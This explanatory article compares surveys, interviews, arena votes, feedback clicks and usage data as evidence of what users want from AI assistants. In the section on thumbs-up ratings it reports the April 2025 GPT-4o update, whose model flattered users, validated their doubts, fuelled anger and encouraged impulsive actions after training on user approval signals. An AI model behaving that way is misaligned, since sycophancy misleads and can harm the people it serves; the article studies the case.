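# Measuring what users want from AI: surveys, revealed preferences and conversation logs compared

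## What does it mean to measure what users want from an AI?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to reply to what people type. The companies that build assistants shape them partly using evidence of what people want. They train assistants on human feedback, as *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, 2026) notes, and increasingly tailor them to preferences that users have stated. The quality of that evidence therefore affects how assistants behave.

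Researchers study what users want from AI in three ways. They ask people in surveys and interviews. They observe what people choose, rate highly, pay for and keep using. They also search conversation logs, the stored text of exchanges between users and a chatbot, for signs of what people care about. The results often disagree. Before deciding which result is wrong, it is worth checking whether the researchers were measuring the same thing. Often they were not, because "want" has at least four meanings in this research.

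### Four senses of "want"

Someone who asks a chatbot to draft replies to her e-mails wants that task done. She also wants the drafts to have certain qualities, perhaps to be short or not to gush. She may have a life goal that she hopes the finished e-mails will make possible. And she holds values, such as honesty or independence, that apply to much more than e-mail.

The task a person wants AI to do can be far removed from the life goal it serves. In *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, some people began by talking about automating their e-mail. When an AI interviewer (a language model that asks research questions and adapts its follow-ups to the answers) asked what that would enable for them, they said they wanted more time with family. A researcher who recorded only the first answer would have had an accurate but incomplete account of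 what they wanted.

A person's values are hard to infer from a task because the same act can fit several of them. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, give the example of a person who has just installed solar panels. The installation alone doesn't show whether the person was motivated by sustainability, economic efficiency, both or neither.

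The three methods do not capture these four things equally well. Logs are full of tasks because people type them in, but few users tell a chatbot what they hope to do with their lives. Ratings show which qualities people like in an answer. Questions can in principle cover all four, but only those the researcher thinks to ask about. Anthropic says it built its interviewing tool because its earlier research had shown a great deal about what people use Claude for, but far less about how they feel about AI or what role they imagine for it. So a survey finding that people want more free time does not contradict a log study finding that they want help with code.

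### Preferences and values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective evaluation that compares options, in the form "this person prefers X to Y", so knowing that someone likes X is not enough to establish a preference.

A *stated preference* is what a person says they want, in a survey, an interview or a written instruction, such as telling a chatbot to be blunt. In the experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), subjects wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make decisions for them, and also made choices that another agent could learn from. The results suggest that people have difficulty putting their preferences into words.

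A *revealed preference* is what a person's choices, ratings, spending or continued use imply that they want. The idea comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version, X counts as at least as good as Y for someone if she ever picks X from a set of options that includes Y. She strictly prefers X if she also never picks Y from a set that includes X. Economists usually add a consistency rule called the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which someone who picks X while Y is available should never pick Y and leave X when both are available.

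Ordinary people break this rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dinner guest who sees one last apple in the fruit basket and politely takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. An observer would wrongly conclude that she prefers no fruit to an apple, when her choice depended on what else was in the basket.

With chatbots, researchers often also don't know what options the user was choosing between. The options are clear when a person rates two answers to the same prompt, but when she keeps using an assistant for a year, the alternative might have been a rival product, a colleague or giving up on the task, and usage records don't list these. Inferring her preferences from this use also assumes that they stayed the same over the year.

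*Stated* preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers, while *revealed* preferences emerge from behaviour under real constraints and trade-offs, according to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which uses the distinction to study language models' own preferences. This contrast justifies dismissing what people say in favour of what they do only if one accepts in full Samuelson's proposal that a preference is simply a pattern of choice. On that view, a person cannot choose against her own preferences, and what she says about them is at most more behaviour. Economists have largely not accepted the proposal in full. If preferences are states of mind, choices and answers are both evidence of them, and either can mislead. The distinction is also less sharp than the two names suggest, since a spoken answer can be treated as behaviour and a click on a "helpful" button is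 surely a kind of statement.

A *value* is a consideration a person treats as a reason for judging things better or worse. Liscio and colleagues adopt a similar view from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something involves seeing it as a source of reasons for action and giving it weight when it is relevant. For example, someone who values privacy will think about her privacy when she decides whether to upload her medical records. A value is more general than a preference because it can explain many preferences, including some the person has not yet formed.

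### What each method records

| Method | What researchers record | Unit of count | Whom they observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys and interviews | Answers to questions, either scores and ticks or free talk for later sorting | People or answers | Those who agree to take part: a sample of a whole population, or users of one product |
| Choices and usage | Ratings, picks between answers, spending, continued use | Choices, rated answers or people | Participants in an experiment, or customers of a service |
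| Conversation logs | The text that users and chatbot exchanged | Conversations or messages | Users of one chatbot in the period sampled |

The unit of count, meaning what a percentage is a share of, is easy to overlook. Chen analyzes PRISM, a public dataset in which people stated their preferences and then rated answers from 21 language models. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 rated answers. A participant who rated many answers has more influence on a share of the answers than on a share of the people. Studies also differ in whom they observe. Anthropic has surveyed Americans in general and interviewed its own users, and only the survey can include people who have never used a chatbot.

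Interviews and logs produce more text than researchers can read, so researchers use language models to sort much of it. A *classifier* is a program that puts each text into one of a fixed set of categories. It is now usually a language model with written instructions. The researcher gives the model a conversation, the categories and their definitions, and the model returns a label. The researcher then runs the same instructions on every conversation in the sample and counts the labels.

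Sometimes researchers start without a list of categories. They can ask the model to describe each text in a few words, but this yields thousands of labels, many of them near-duplicates. To group the labels, they turn each one into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Treated as coordinates, these numbers should place "saving time" near "efficiency" and some way from "honesty". An algorithm called *k-means* then sorts the points into *k* groups, or *clusters*, where *k* is a number the researcher picks. It places *k* centres among the points, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. A person or a language model then has to name the clusters. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus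 and colleagues, 2025) used this method on conversations with Claude.

Researchers still have to decide what to look for. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review for economists, points out that a model can easily draft many plausible definitions of one concept, each covering slightly different cases. The researcher still has to choose the one that fits the research question.

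### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a student fills in a questionnaire about AI writing help and gives "frank criticism of my essays" the highest score. A week later, in an experiment, she reads two comments on one of her essays, a blunt one saying that the argument fails in the third paragraph and a flattering one calling the piece compelling apart from a few misplaced commas. She rates the flattering comment higher. Meanwhile, the company whose chatbot she uses runs a classifier over its logs. It assigns the tag "efficiency" to a conversation in which she asked for a quick way to shorten an essay due that night.

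Her questionnaire answer is good evidence that she endorses frank criticism when she thinks about her essays in general. It is weaker evidence that she would enjoy such criticism or recognise it. She may have pictured a tactful tutor, and may also have given the answer she thought a serious student should give.

The rating shows that she scored the flattering comment above the blunt one on one occasion, but not that she did so because of the flattery. The flattering comment may have been shorter or better laid out. Or the blunt one may have been wrong about the third paragraph, in which case her rating is consistent with wanting frank criticism, provided it is correct. The rating also doesn't show how she would have scored a comment that was both frank and kind.

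The tag is weakest as evidence about her as a person. It records that a language model, following certain instructions, classed something in her messages as efficiency. She was in a hurry that night and may or may not care about efficiency on other nights. The missing tag for "honesty" means only that the subject did not come up. Huang and colleagues give a real example, in which a user wanted shorter titles for artificial fruit cakes and plastic chillies on a shopping site. The model listed the user's values as clarity, conciseness and efficiency. The user certainly wanted these qualities in a product title, but Huang and colleagues grant that conversations alone cannot fully determine anyone's underlying values.

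So the three records need not contradict one another, because one concerns a quality she approves of, another a pair of texts she compared, and the third a task she had to finish. None of them includes her life goal, which might be to become a journalist or just to pass the course.

### Validity, reliability and the missing answer key

Two terms from psychology help in judging such records. A measure is *reliable* if it gives the same result when repeated, and *valid* if it captures what it is meant to capture. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating AI systems that people use, notes that a measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, a classifier that tags every mention of a deadline as "efficiency" will do the same tomorrow, but that consistency doesn't show that the tag is right. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, distinguishes random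 from systematic measurement errors. Averaging over many repetitions shrinks random errors but not systematic ones, which go in the same direction each time.

Strictly, validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not the score itself. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) takes this point from the psychologist Samuel Messick. The student's rating may be valid evidence of which comment pleased her that day but poor evidence of which would improve her writing. The paper also gives Messick's two main ways a measure can go wrong. It can leave out part of what it should cover, as her log leaves out frankness, or it can be affected by something irrelevant, as her rating would be if she was rewarding brevity.

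A teacher can find out whether a multiple-choice spelling test works by dictating words to the same pupils and comparing the results. It is hard to find an equivalent check for measures of what users want from an AI. Human readers can check whether a classifier's label fits a conversation, and researchers do this, but it tests the label against the text, not against what the user wanted. The obvious authority on what the user wants is the user, but asking her is one of the methods under examination, and so is watching her for longer. Some philosophers and psychologists also hold that people construct many of their preferences when someone elicits them, and that the framing of the question influences the result. If so, in those cases there was no settled answer beforehand for any method to find.

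Psychologists faced this difficulty in measuring traits such as anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that when no single measure is fully adequate, researchers have to judge a test by a pattern of evidence, namely whether it correlates with the things it should if it measures the trait, and not with the things it shouldn't. They acknowledged that if two tests that should agree do not, the correlation alone cannot show whether the problem is in one test, the other, or the idea of the trait.

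Measures can also agree for the wrong reason. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. It reprints figures from a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty using both classmates' ratings and a word-association test. The method affected the scores more than the trait did. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated .74 with their ratings of honesty, but only .13 with courtesy on the word-association test.

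The same problem arises with values. In *Values in Words* (2014), Boyd, Wilson and colleagues had 767 people write about the values that guide their lives and complete a standard 57-item questionnaire. The themes of the essays matched the questionnaire scores in sensible directions, but far more weakly than one would expect if both measured the same thing. Boyd and colleagues concluded that questionnaires are inadequate for something as complex as values, partly because the essays better predicted what people did. They may be right, but the behavior data also came from essays that the same people wrote for the same survey, so the shared method may explain some of the advantage.

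For the invented student, then, a researcher would have to work from predictions about what she will say and do. If she does want frank criticism, she should say so again next month, rate blunt comments above flattering ones that are equally accurate, short and well laid out, and keep returning to a blunt assistant if given one. If she repeated her answer but did neither of the other two, the researcher would still not know whether she had misjudged herself or whether "frank" had meant something gentler to her than it did to the person who wrote the comments.

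## What do surveys and interviews show, and how far does the question shape the answer?

In late 2025 Anthropic asked two large groups what they hoped for from AI. It used an AI to interview 80,508 Claude users and had the polling company YouGov survey almost 52,000 Americans. Only 9.4% of the Claude users mainly wanted AI to solve problems such as disease or poverty, while 48% of the Americans put curing diseases among their top three hopes. The two groups may well want different things, but Anthropic also asked them very different questions.

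### The 81,000 interviews

For one week in December, Anthropic invited Claude users to a 10- to 15-minute interview conducted by a version of Claude. Those who accepted came from 159 countries and answered in 70 languages. Researchers set the main questions in advance, and the model generated the follow-ups.

Two participants later published their transcripts, as *anthropic research subject #80,508* and *what the ai*, and the main questions are the same in both. The interviewer first asked what the person had last used a chatbot for. It then asked them to imagine waving a magic wand so that AI could "help you with anything in your life". Later it asked for a time when AI had come close to that vision, and only then whether AI might develop in ways that went against that vision or their values.

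A classifier built on Claude then read each interview and gave the person a single main want. Anthropic reports these shares:

| Main want | Share of people | What the category covers |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Handing over routine tasks to concentrate on harder, more valuable work |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Personal growth, wellbeing, emotional support, companionship |
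| Life management | 13.5% | Help with schedules, planning and mental load |
| Time freedom | 11.1% | More time for family, friends, hobbies and rest |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Income and economic security |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Progress on disease, poverty, climate or inequality |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | Starting and growing a business |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | Acquiring knowledge and skills |
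| Creative expression | 5.6% | Making art, games, music, films or books |

About 1% of people described no wish at all.

The order of this list depends partly on how finely Anthropic divided the categories. Professional excellence comes first, and together with entrepreneurship it accounts for 27.5% of people. But life management, time freedom and financial independence, which Anthropic describes as making room for life, add up to 34.3%. A journalist could use the same table to report that people mostly want either help with their work or relief from it.

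Assigning each person only one want also hides their other wants. Anthropic separately counted everyone who discussed certain benefits of AI at any point in the interview. Half talked about saving time and a third about learning, although learning was the main want of only 8.4%. A low share in the table therefore doesn't mean that few people care about a benefit, though mentioning one is not the same as wanting it most.

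### What the follow-up questions changed

A participant in *what the ai* first wished for help with the technical side of 3D modelling. The interviewer then asked what that would open up in their life, and what "larger hope or vision" lay behind it. The participant replied that they could work on their own games far more often and learn faster. The first answer was a specific task, while the second fit both creative expression and learning, and the classifier had to pick one of those categories.

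In the other transcript, the participant wanted AI to take over research, organising and planning, which sounds like life management. Two follow-ups later, they compared themselves to a symphony conductor and said they cared about controlling the quality of what they made. That sounds more like professional excellence, or perhaps creative expression.

Like those who had begun with their e-mail, many other people first talked about productivity and then about life outside work. A freelancer in Japan wanted to spend less brain power on clients' problems so they could read more books. Anthropic puts 11% of people in the category "time freedom" because they saw productivity as a way to free up time for relationships and leisure. It doesn't report how many people would have been categorized differently without the follow-up, so the size of the effect is unknown.

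The follow-up may have changed people's answers by uncovering what they had wanted all along, or by shifting the subject from a task to a life goal. Someone asked about their "larger hope" will try to supply one, and if you ask almost anyone what faster e-mails are for, they will eventually mention family, money or freedom. These answers can be sincere, but they make the table largely a ranking of life goals. A team deciding which feature to build next might learn more from the first answers.

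It therefore matters how hard the interviewer pushed, and in which direction. Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, note that Anthropic did not specify the prompts or hypotheses behind the follow-up questions. The published transcripts include the interviewer's questions to two people, but not its instructions.

The classifier adds further uncertainty because Anthropic's main account of the study gives no figure for how often human readers agreed with its labels. The nearest evidence comes from similar texts. Before the December study, Anthropic (2025) tested the interviewer on 1,250 professionals: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 creatives and 125 scientists. In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) used a different model to sort those transcripts into their own categories, which concerned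 how AI use hides the work behind a result. Two people also coded 50 of the transcripts by hand. Their agreement with the model was 0.66 and 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Wishes may be harder to sort. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 short descriptions from PRISM of how an AI should behave. Two human readers reached a kappa of only 0.49, and agreement between human and model was 0.55. If Anthropic's categories are equally hard to apply, the order of those with similar shares means little. With 80,508 people, chance variation in who took part would shift a 9% share by only about 0.2 percentage points either way, but a classifier that regularly confused entrepreneurship with financial independence could shift it by much more.

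### The Anthropic Public Record

The second study, the first Anthropic Public Record, was a conventional survey that Anthropic (2026) plans to repeat regularly. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel between November 1 and December 11, 2025. It sampled each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico separately, aiming for about 1,000 people in most of them.

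Within each state's sample, YouGov set quotas for age, gender, education, and race and ethnicity. For example, once a state had enough graduates, the remaining places went to people without degrees. Because the state samples were similar in size, small states would have had too much influence on national figures, so the analysis weighted the whole sample to match census figures for state and the four quota characteristics. A person from Wyoming counted as less than one person, and a Californian as more than one.

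Anthropic gives a national margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, but this covers only chance variation in sampling. People who choose to join an online panel may differ from their neighbours in ways that the weights don't adjust for, such as their interest in technology. The Pew Research Center instead recruits its panel by posting invitations to a random sample of home addresses, so people can decline to join but can't volunteer.

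YouGov asked respondents to choose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's came first with 48%, ahead of helping people with disabilities (36%). Technological progress and making life easier in general tied at 23%. Therapy and reducing loneliness came at the bottom. If everyone used all three choices, the average hope would get just under 18%, so the 48% for curing diseases is far higher than the format alone would produce.

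### Why 48% and 9.4% can both be right

The interviewer asked what AI could do in the person's own life, after an introduction that also mentioned AI's role in "your life", whereas YouGov asked for people's hopes for AI. Someone who hopes AI will cure Alzheimer's could therefore still have asked the interviewer for help with bookkeeping. The line between a personal and a social wish is not always clear, though. Anthropic illustrates societal transformation with a software engineer in Poland who hopes for a cure for their daughter's neural disorder.

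The list itself probably mattered too, because it is easier to recognise "curing diseases" as a hope than to think of one in response to an open question. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat the open answers in their study as "top of mind" preferences for this reason. Those answers averaged 40 words, in a survey of about 20 questions that took a median of 13 minutes.

The questions also allowed different numbers of answers, three for the 48% figure and one for the 9.4%. The 48% therefore includes people for whom curing disease was only a third choice. The published figure doesn't show how many put it first, and that share could in principle be anything from zero to 48%. As an illustration, if those who chose it were equally likely to have placed it first, second or third, 16% would have put it first, which is much closer to 9.4%.

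Finally, the respondents differed. Claude users had already found everyday uses for AI, which may have made practical wishes come to mind more easily, and most of them lived outside the United States.

The data cannot show how much each of these causes contributed, because all of them changed at once. Separating them would take an experiment that randomly assigned the two questions among both users and non-users and varied the number of answers allowed. Without such an experiment, it would be a mistake to conclude that the public is more altruistic than Claude's users.

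There is some evidence that Claude users do express hopes for society when prompted to think about it. In a user survey that Anthropic (2026) launched in April 2026, the final question invited people to "dream big" about what an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. About a third hoped that its gains would be widely shared. An answer could count towards several themes, which makes the figure higher than if each answer had been counted only under its main want, but the question also drew people's attention away from their own tasks.

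The results on job loss follow the same pattern. In the Public Record, respondents went through 20 possible harms, marked each one that concerned them and rated how worried they were. 64% were at least "somewhat worried" about job loss. In the interviews, only 22.3% raised jobs or the economy when asked what would go against their vision or values, even though this category also included inequality and stagnant wages.

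Differences between users and the public seem unlikely to explain most of that gap. Among Americans who use AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss in the Public Record, while 24.6% of the North American interviewees brought up jobs or the economy. A list with a low threshold captures mild worries that people would not mention unprompted. For a related reason, Anthropic warns against comparing the survey's hopes with its fears. Respondents could choose only three hopes but mark all 20 harms, so the higher figure for fears (64% against 48%) doesn't mean that fear outweighs hope.

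Other open questions produce different answers. YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask over 1,100 American volunteers what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies, and the volunteers wanted AI kept safe, transparent and under human control. In the PRISM answers, where people imagined instructing an AI how to behave, 49% asked for truthfulness and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. Neither safety nor truthfulness is among the nine main wants, but people wishing for help with their lives have little reason to mention them.

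### Where self-report goes wrong

Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) observe in *Surveys Considered Harmful?* that calls to involve the public in decisions about AI have led to more surveys on the subject. Even when well worded, these surveys depend on what people are able and willing to say about themselves.

The order of questions can influence the answers. Anthropic's interviewer asked about hopes before concerns, and Anthropic acknowledges that this may have led people to dwell on the positive and put less effort into later answers. *What do you want from AI?*, an essay on the study, reports rates of substantive answers that fit this, at 97.6% for the question about people's wish for AI and 88.1% for the one about concerns. But people with no particular worries would also lower the second figure.

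The order of the questions may also partly explain one of Anthropic's main findings, that people who talk about a benefit of AI are more likely to talk about the matching harm. Anthropic argues that the interview's structure can't fully explain this, because a structural effect should be about equally strong for every topic, whereas the pairs occurred together between 1.6 and 3.0 times as often as expected. This is a reasonable argument against a uniform effect, but it is weaker against one that varies by topic. The effect could vary because the interviewer asked what would be contrary to a vision the person had just described, and some visions have a much more obvious downside than others.

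Many subjects also go unmentioned in open interviews. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) used the same interviews to study work, and found that 42% of people had given no clear indication of whether AI made them more productive. Some may have noticed no difference, and others may not have brought the subject up. Anthropic recommends confirming such findings with structured surveys that include direct questions on the topic.

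Rating scales have a different problem, which is that scores often cluster near the top. After the pilot interviews, 97.6% of the professionals rated their satisfaction with the conversation at 5 or more out of 7, and 49.6% gave the maximum. Nearly everyone seems to have been content, but these scores reveal little about what would have pleased people more. If Anthropic improved the interviewer, about half of the participants couldn't give it a higher score. The participants also didn't rate a human interviewer for comparison, so their scores don't establish that they preferred the AI. Asking people to choose three items from 17 avoids this clustering because they can't choose everything, but it gives their third choice as much weight as their first.

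The magic wand question in the Public Record also let people hope for a cure for cancer without considering what money or privacy they would give up for it. People were more guarded when asked about their own jobs. Three quarters thought AI was at least as good as humans at research, yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work, even on the tasks where they rated it most capable. They may have been thinking of their pay, or of how much they enjoy those tasks. A question about hopes for AI in general would have missed this reluctance.

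People may also adjust their answers to look good, which survey researchers call *social desirability bias*. In the pilot, 65% of participants described AI's main role in their work as "augmentation" (working on tasks with them) and 35% as "automation" (doing tasks for them). Anthropic's records of Claude use showed a more even split, with 47% augmentation and 49% automation. Anthropic mentions that participants may have exaggerated their own part in the work, but also notes that the two samples contained different people, that participants may have used other companies' assistants, and that users may rework an answer after the chat ends. The 65% is also a share of people, while the 47% is a share of tasks. Someone who mostly works alongside AI may still hand it dozens of small jobs, so both figures could be accurate.

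The professionals' remarks about their colleagues give better grounds for suspecting social pressure. In the general workforce sample, 69% mentioned the stigma of using AI at work, and one fact-checker had said nothing when a colleague said they hated AI. Van Nuenen and colleagues found that workers readily let AI hide their uncertainty from others. Where the subject came up in an interview, 93.2% of cases involved creating or allowing such concealment. Yet these workers told the interviewer about it, and one software developer admitted that AI had done all the work on a project the developer appeared to lead. Someone who wanted above all to impress the interviewer would be unlikely to volunteer that, so the bias probably depends a good deal on who is listening.

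### What only asking can reach

Despite these faults, some wants are hard to observe without asking. People who don't use AI leave no conversations to analyse, and their views differ from those of users. In the Public Record, 70% of them worried about job loss, compared with 54% of people who use AI at work every day. The pilot also included lawyers, accountants and healthcare workers whose employers barred them from using AI. They expected to automate many tasks once the rules changed, but they had no current use at work to log.

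Unmet wants are also invisible in chat logs. In the December interviews, 18.9% of people said that AI had not delivered on their vision. One German participant wanted AI to clean the windows and empty the dishwasher, leaving time to paint and write poetry, but few people would type that request into a chatbot. The scientists in the pilot wanted AI that could generate hypotheses and design experiments, but they didn't trust it with core research, so they used it for tasks such as writing manuscripts and fixing analysis code. A researcher who saw only their chats could easily have concluded that those tasks were all they wanted help with.

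People's fears about AI don't simply follow from how they use it either. In the Public Record, 56% of Americans worried about becoming mentally dependent on AI, but only about a fifth of them said that losing access to it tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. Looking for the most dependent users would therefore have picked out many people who weren't worried about dependence.

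## What do users' choices and usage reveal?

Researchers can study what users want without asking them, by observing which answers they pick, whether they pay for a subscription and whether they open ChatGPT again the next day. This avoids some of the problems of self-report, such as the temptation to impress an interviewer. But researchers then have to infer what users want from what they do, which requires assumptions about what they were choosing between and why.

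### Side-by-side votes

Public arenas collect large numbers of votes comparing AI models' answers. On the best-known one, Arena (2026), formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors see two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The site uses these votes to rate and rank the models.

Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. Arenas instead use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each AI model a score, β, and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores:

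P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB))

Suppose A wins 75 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 80 of 120 against C. The odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, and their natural logarithms, 1.10 and 0.69, are the gaps between the scores. Only gaps matter, so we can set C at 0, which puts B at 0.69 and A at 1.79. The odds of A beating C should then be 6 to 1, a win rate of about 86%, even though nobody has compared them. If voters later compared them and A won only 60% of the time, no set of scores would fit all three results exactly. The computer would choose the scores that made the votes as a whole most probable. Arenas usually rescale the scores so that a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, which would put A 191 points ahead of B in the original example.

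Giving each model a single score also assumes that one ranking can represent everyone. If 60 voters in 100 always prefer A's chatty answers and 40 always prefer B's terse ones, A gets the same modest lead as it would if all 100 only slightly preferred A. The difference might not matter to a company choosing one default personality, but it would be wrong to conclude that the typical user slightly prefers chatty answers.

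The votes also vary by chance. In a sample leaderboard published with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking code, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1124, with a 95% interval of 1118 to 1131. Arena's current leaderboards also show a "rank spread", the range of positions a model might plausibly hold. These ranges don't account for errors caused by how models enter the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised Arena for letting some companies test models privately and report scores selectively. A company that tests ten near-identical versions and publishes only the highest score will tend to publish one that is high partly by luck. The paper also found that makers of proprietary models had much better access to arena data, which could help them tune models to arena voters in particular.

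Even with clean data, a vote reflects a preference about assistants in general only if the voter's prompt resembles what she would normally ask and she can judge the answers. She also doesn't have to keep using the model she votes for. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes an arena that partly addresses this by placing comparisons inside ordinary chats. After each vote, the interface nudges the user to continue with the winning model, though she can refuse.

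### Adjusting for length and formatting

In 2024 some small models ranked surprisingly high on Chatbot Arena, while Claude ranked lower than many people's experience suggested. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, investigated whether voters were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers. They added the differences in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists to the Bradley-Terry calculation. With length alone, the log of A's odds becomes:

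βA − βB + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Here γ is the effect of length, estimated together with the models' scores. The effect of length can be separated from the scores because each model's answers vary in length, so the data include votes where A's answer was longer than B's and votes where it was shorter. Dividing by the combined length makes the measure proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) hardly matters between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but matters a lot between answers of 20 and 40.

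Suppose A's answers are usually twice as long as B's, so the fraction is 1/3, and γ is 1.5. Length then accounts for 0.50 of A's 1.10 lead. If the answers were equally long, A's lead would be 0.60, and it would win about 65% of votes instead of 75%.

The real adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar adjustment that also covers loading time, since a voter may favour an answer because it appeared quickly.

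Adjusting the ranking for length and lists may remove real preferences as well as errors. Some voters may like lists because they make an answer easier to use, in which case the adjustment removes part of what those voters want. Others may mistake length for thoroughness, in which case it removes an error. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the votes alone. Li and colleagues also warn that length and quality can have a common cause. A worked explanation makes the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, so the adjustment may take away credit that the model deserves. They hoped to settle such questions with randomised trials.

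### Thumbs-up, thumbs-down and the GPT-4o rollback

A user who clicks thumbs-up rates one answer without explicitly comparing it with another, though she may be judging it against what she expected or what she got last week. A company that uses these clicks to infer which version of an assistant people prefer has to assume that users of both versions apply the same standard, that those who click resemble those who don't, and that they are rewarding good answers and not just pleasant ones.

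The last of these assumptions caused problems for OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during part of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and the model becomes more likely to produce highly rated ones. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considered it useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

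Before launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The results suggested that users liked the update, and most of OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. OpenAI launched the update based on the positive signals from users.

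OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was weaker confirmation than it may have seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then counted thumbs-ups as evidence that the training had worked. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, agreement between such similar methods is closer to reliability than to validity. The testers' impressions were less precise, but they came from a different method.

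OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was only that the changes may have combined to cause the problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It still needs a good measure of long-term satisfaction, whether or not short-term choices deserve less weight.

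### Copying, regenerating and replying

Some behaviour looks like a judgement of an answer even though the user didn't mean to give one. Copying an answer suggests approval, but a user might copy it to show a colleague how wrong it is. Asking for a new answer suggests disappointment, but someone looking for a cat's name might do it five times because they enjoy seeing more options. A user who asks when the chemist closes has no reason to press anything after reading the answer, so they may leave no signal at all.

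A user's next message can also show how they felt about an answer. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used a classifier to look for satisfaction or dissatisfaction in these messages. By July 2025, interactions classified as good were more than four times as common as those classified as bad. The ratio was above seven for self-expression, which includes small talk and personal reflection, but 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media.

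These results do not necessarily show that ChatGPT was better at conversation than at code, because people making small talk are more likely to say something nice, while a programmer whose code works may just close the window. Human readers also found satisfaction hard to identify. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the study, reports that the validation used 149 public conversations and that people agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.13.

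### Returning and paying

According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The increase in messages is decent evidence that people found ChatGPT worth using more. The doubling in kinds of task is harder to interpret because the count is cumulative, so it still includes image generation for someone who tried it once and hated it.

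Chatterji and colleagues also found that messages per weekly active user had grown within every group of users who signed up in the same period. They attribute this to better models and to people gradually discovering new uses. But people who stop using ChatGPT drop out of that average. If light users left and heavy users stayed, the average could rise without anyone sending more messages.

Treating return visits as a preference for a particular assistant also assumes that users could easily switch to another. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. About four in five had tried a second assistant, but only 43% used different ones as their main tool for different tasks. When users rated habit as a reason for choosing their main assistant, the lowest average was 3.3 out of 5, among those who mainly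 used Claude. Switching also becomes harder as an assistant accumulates a person's files, preferences and past conversations.

Payment seems like stronger evidence of what users want when they spend their own money. In Zou's survey, 28% of Microsoft Copilot's users had a paid plan, not far below ChatGPT's 32%. But among those with paid plans, 79% of ChatGPT's users paid for it themselves, compared with 28% of Copilot's. The others had it through an employer or school, so their subscriptions mostly reflect an IT department's choice.

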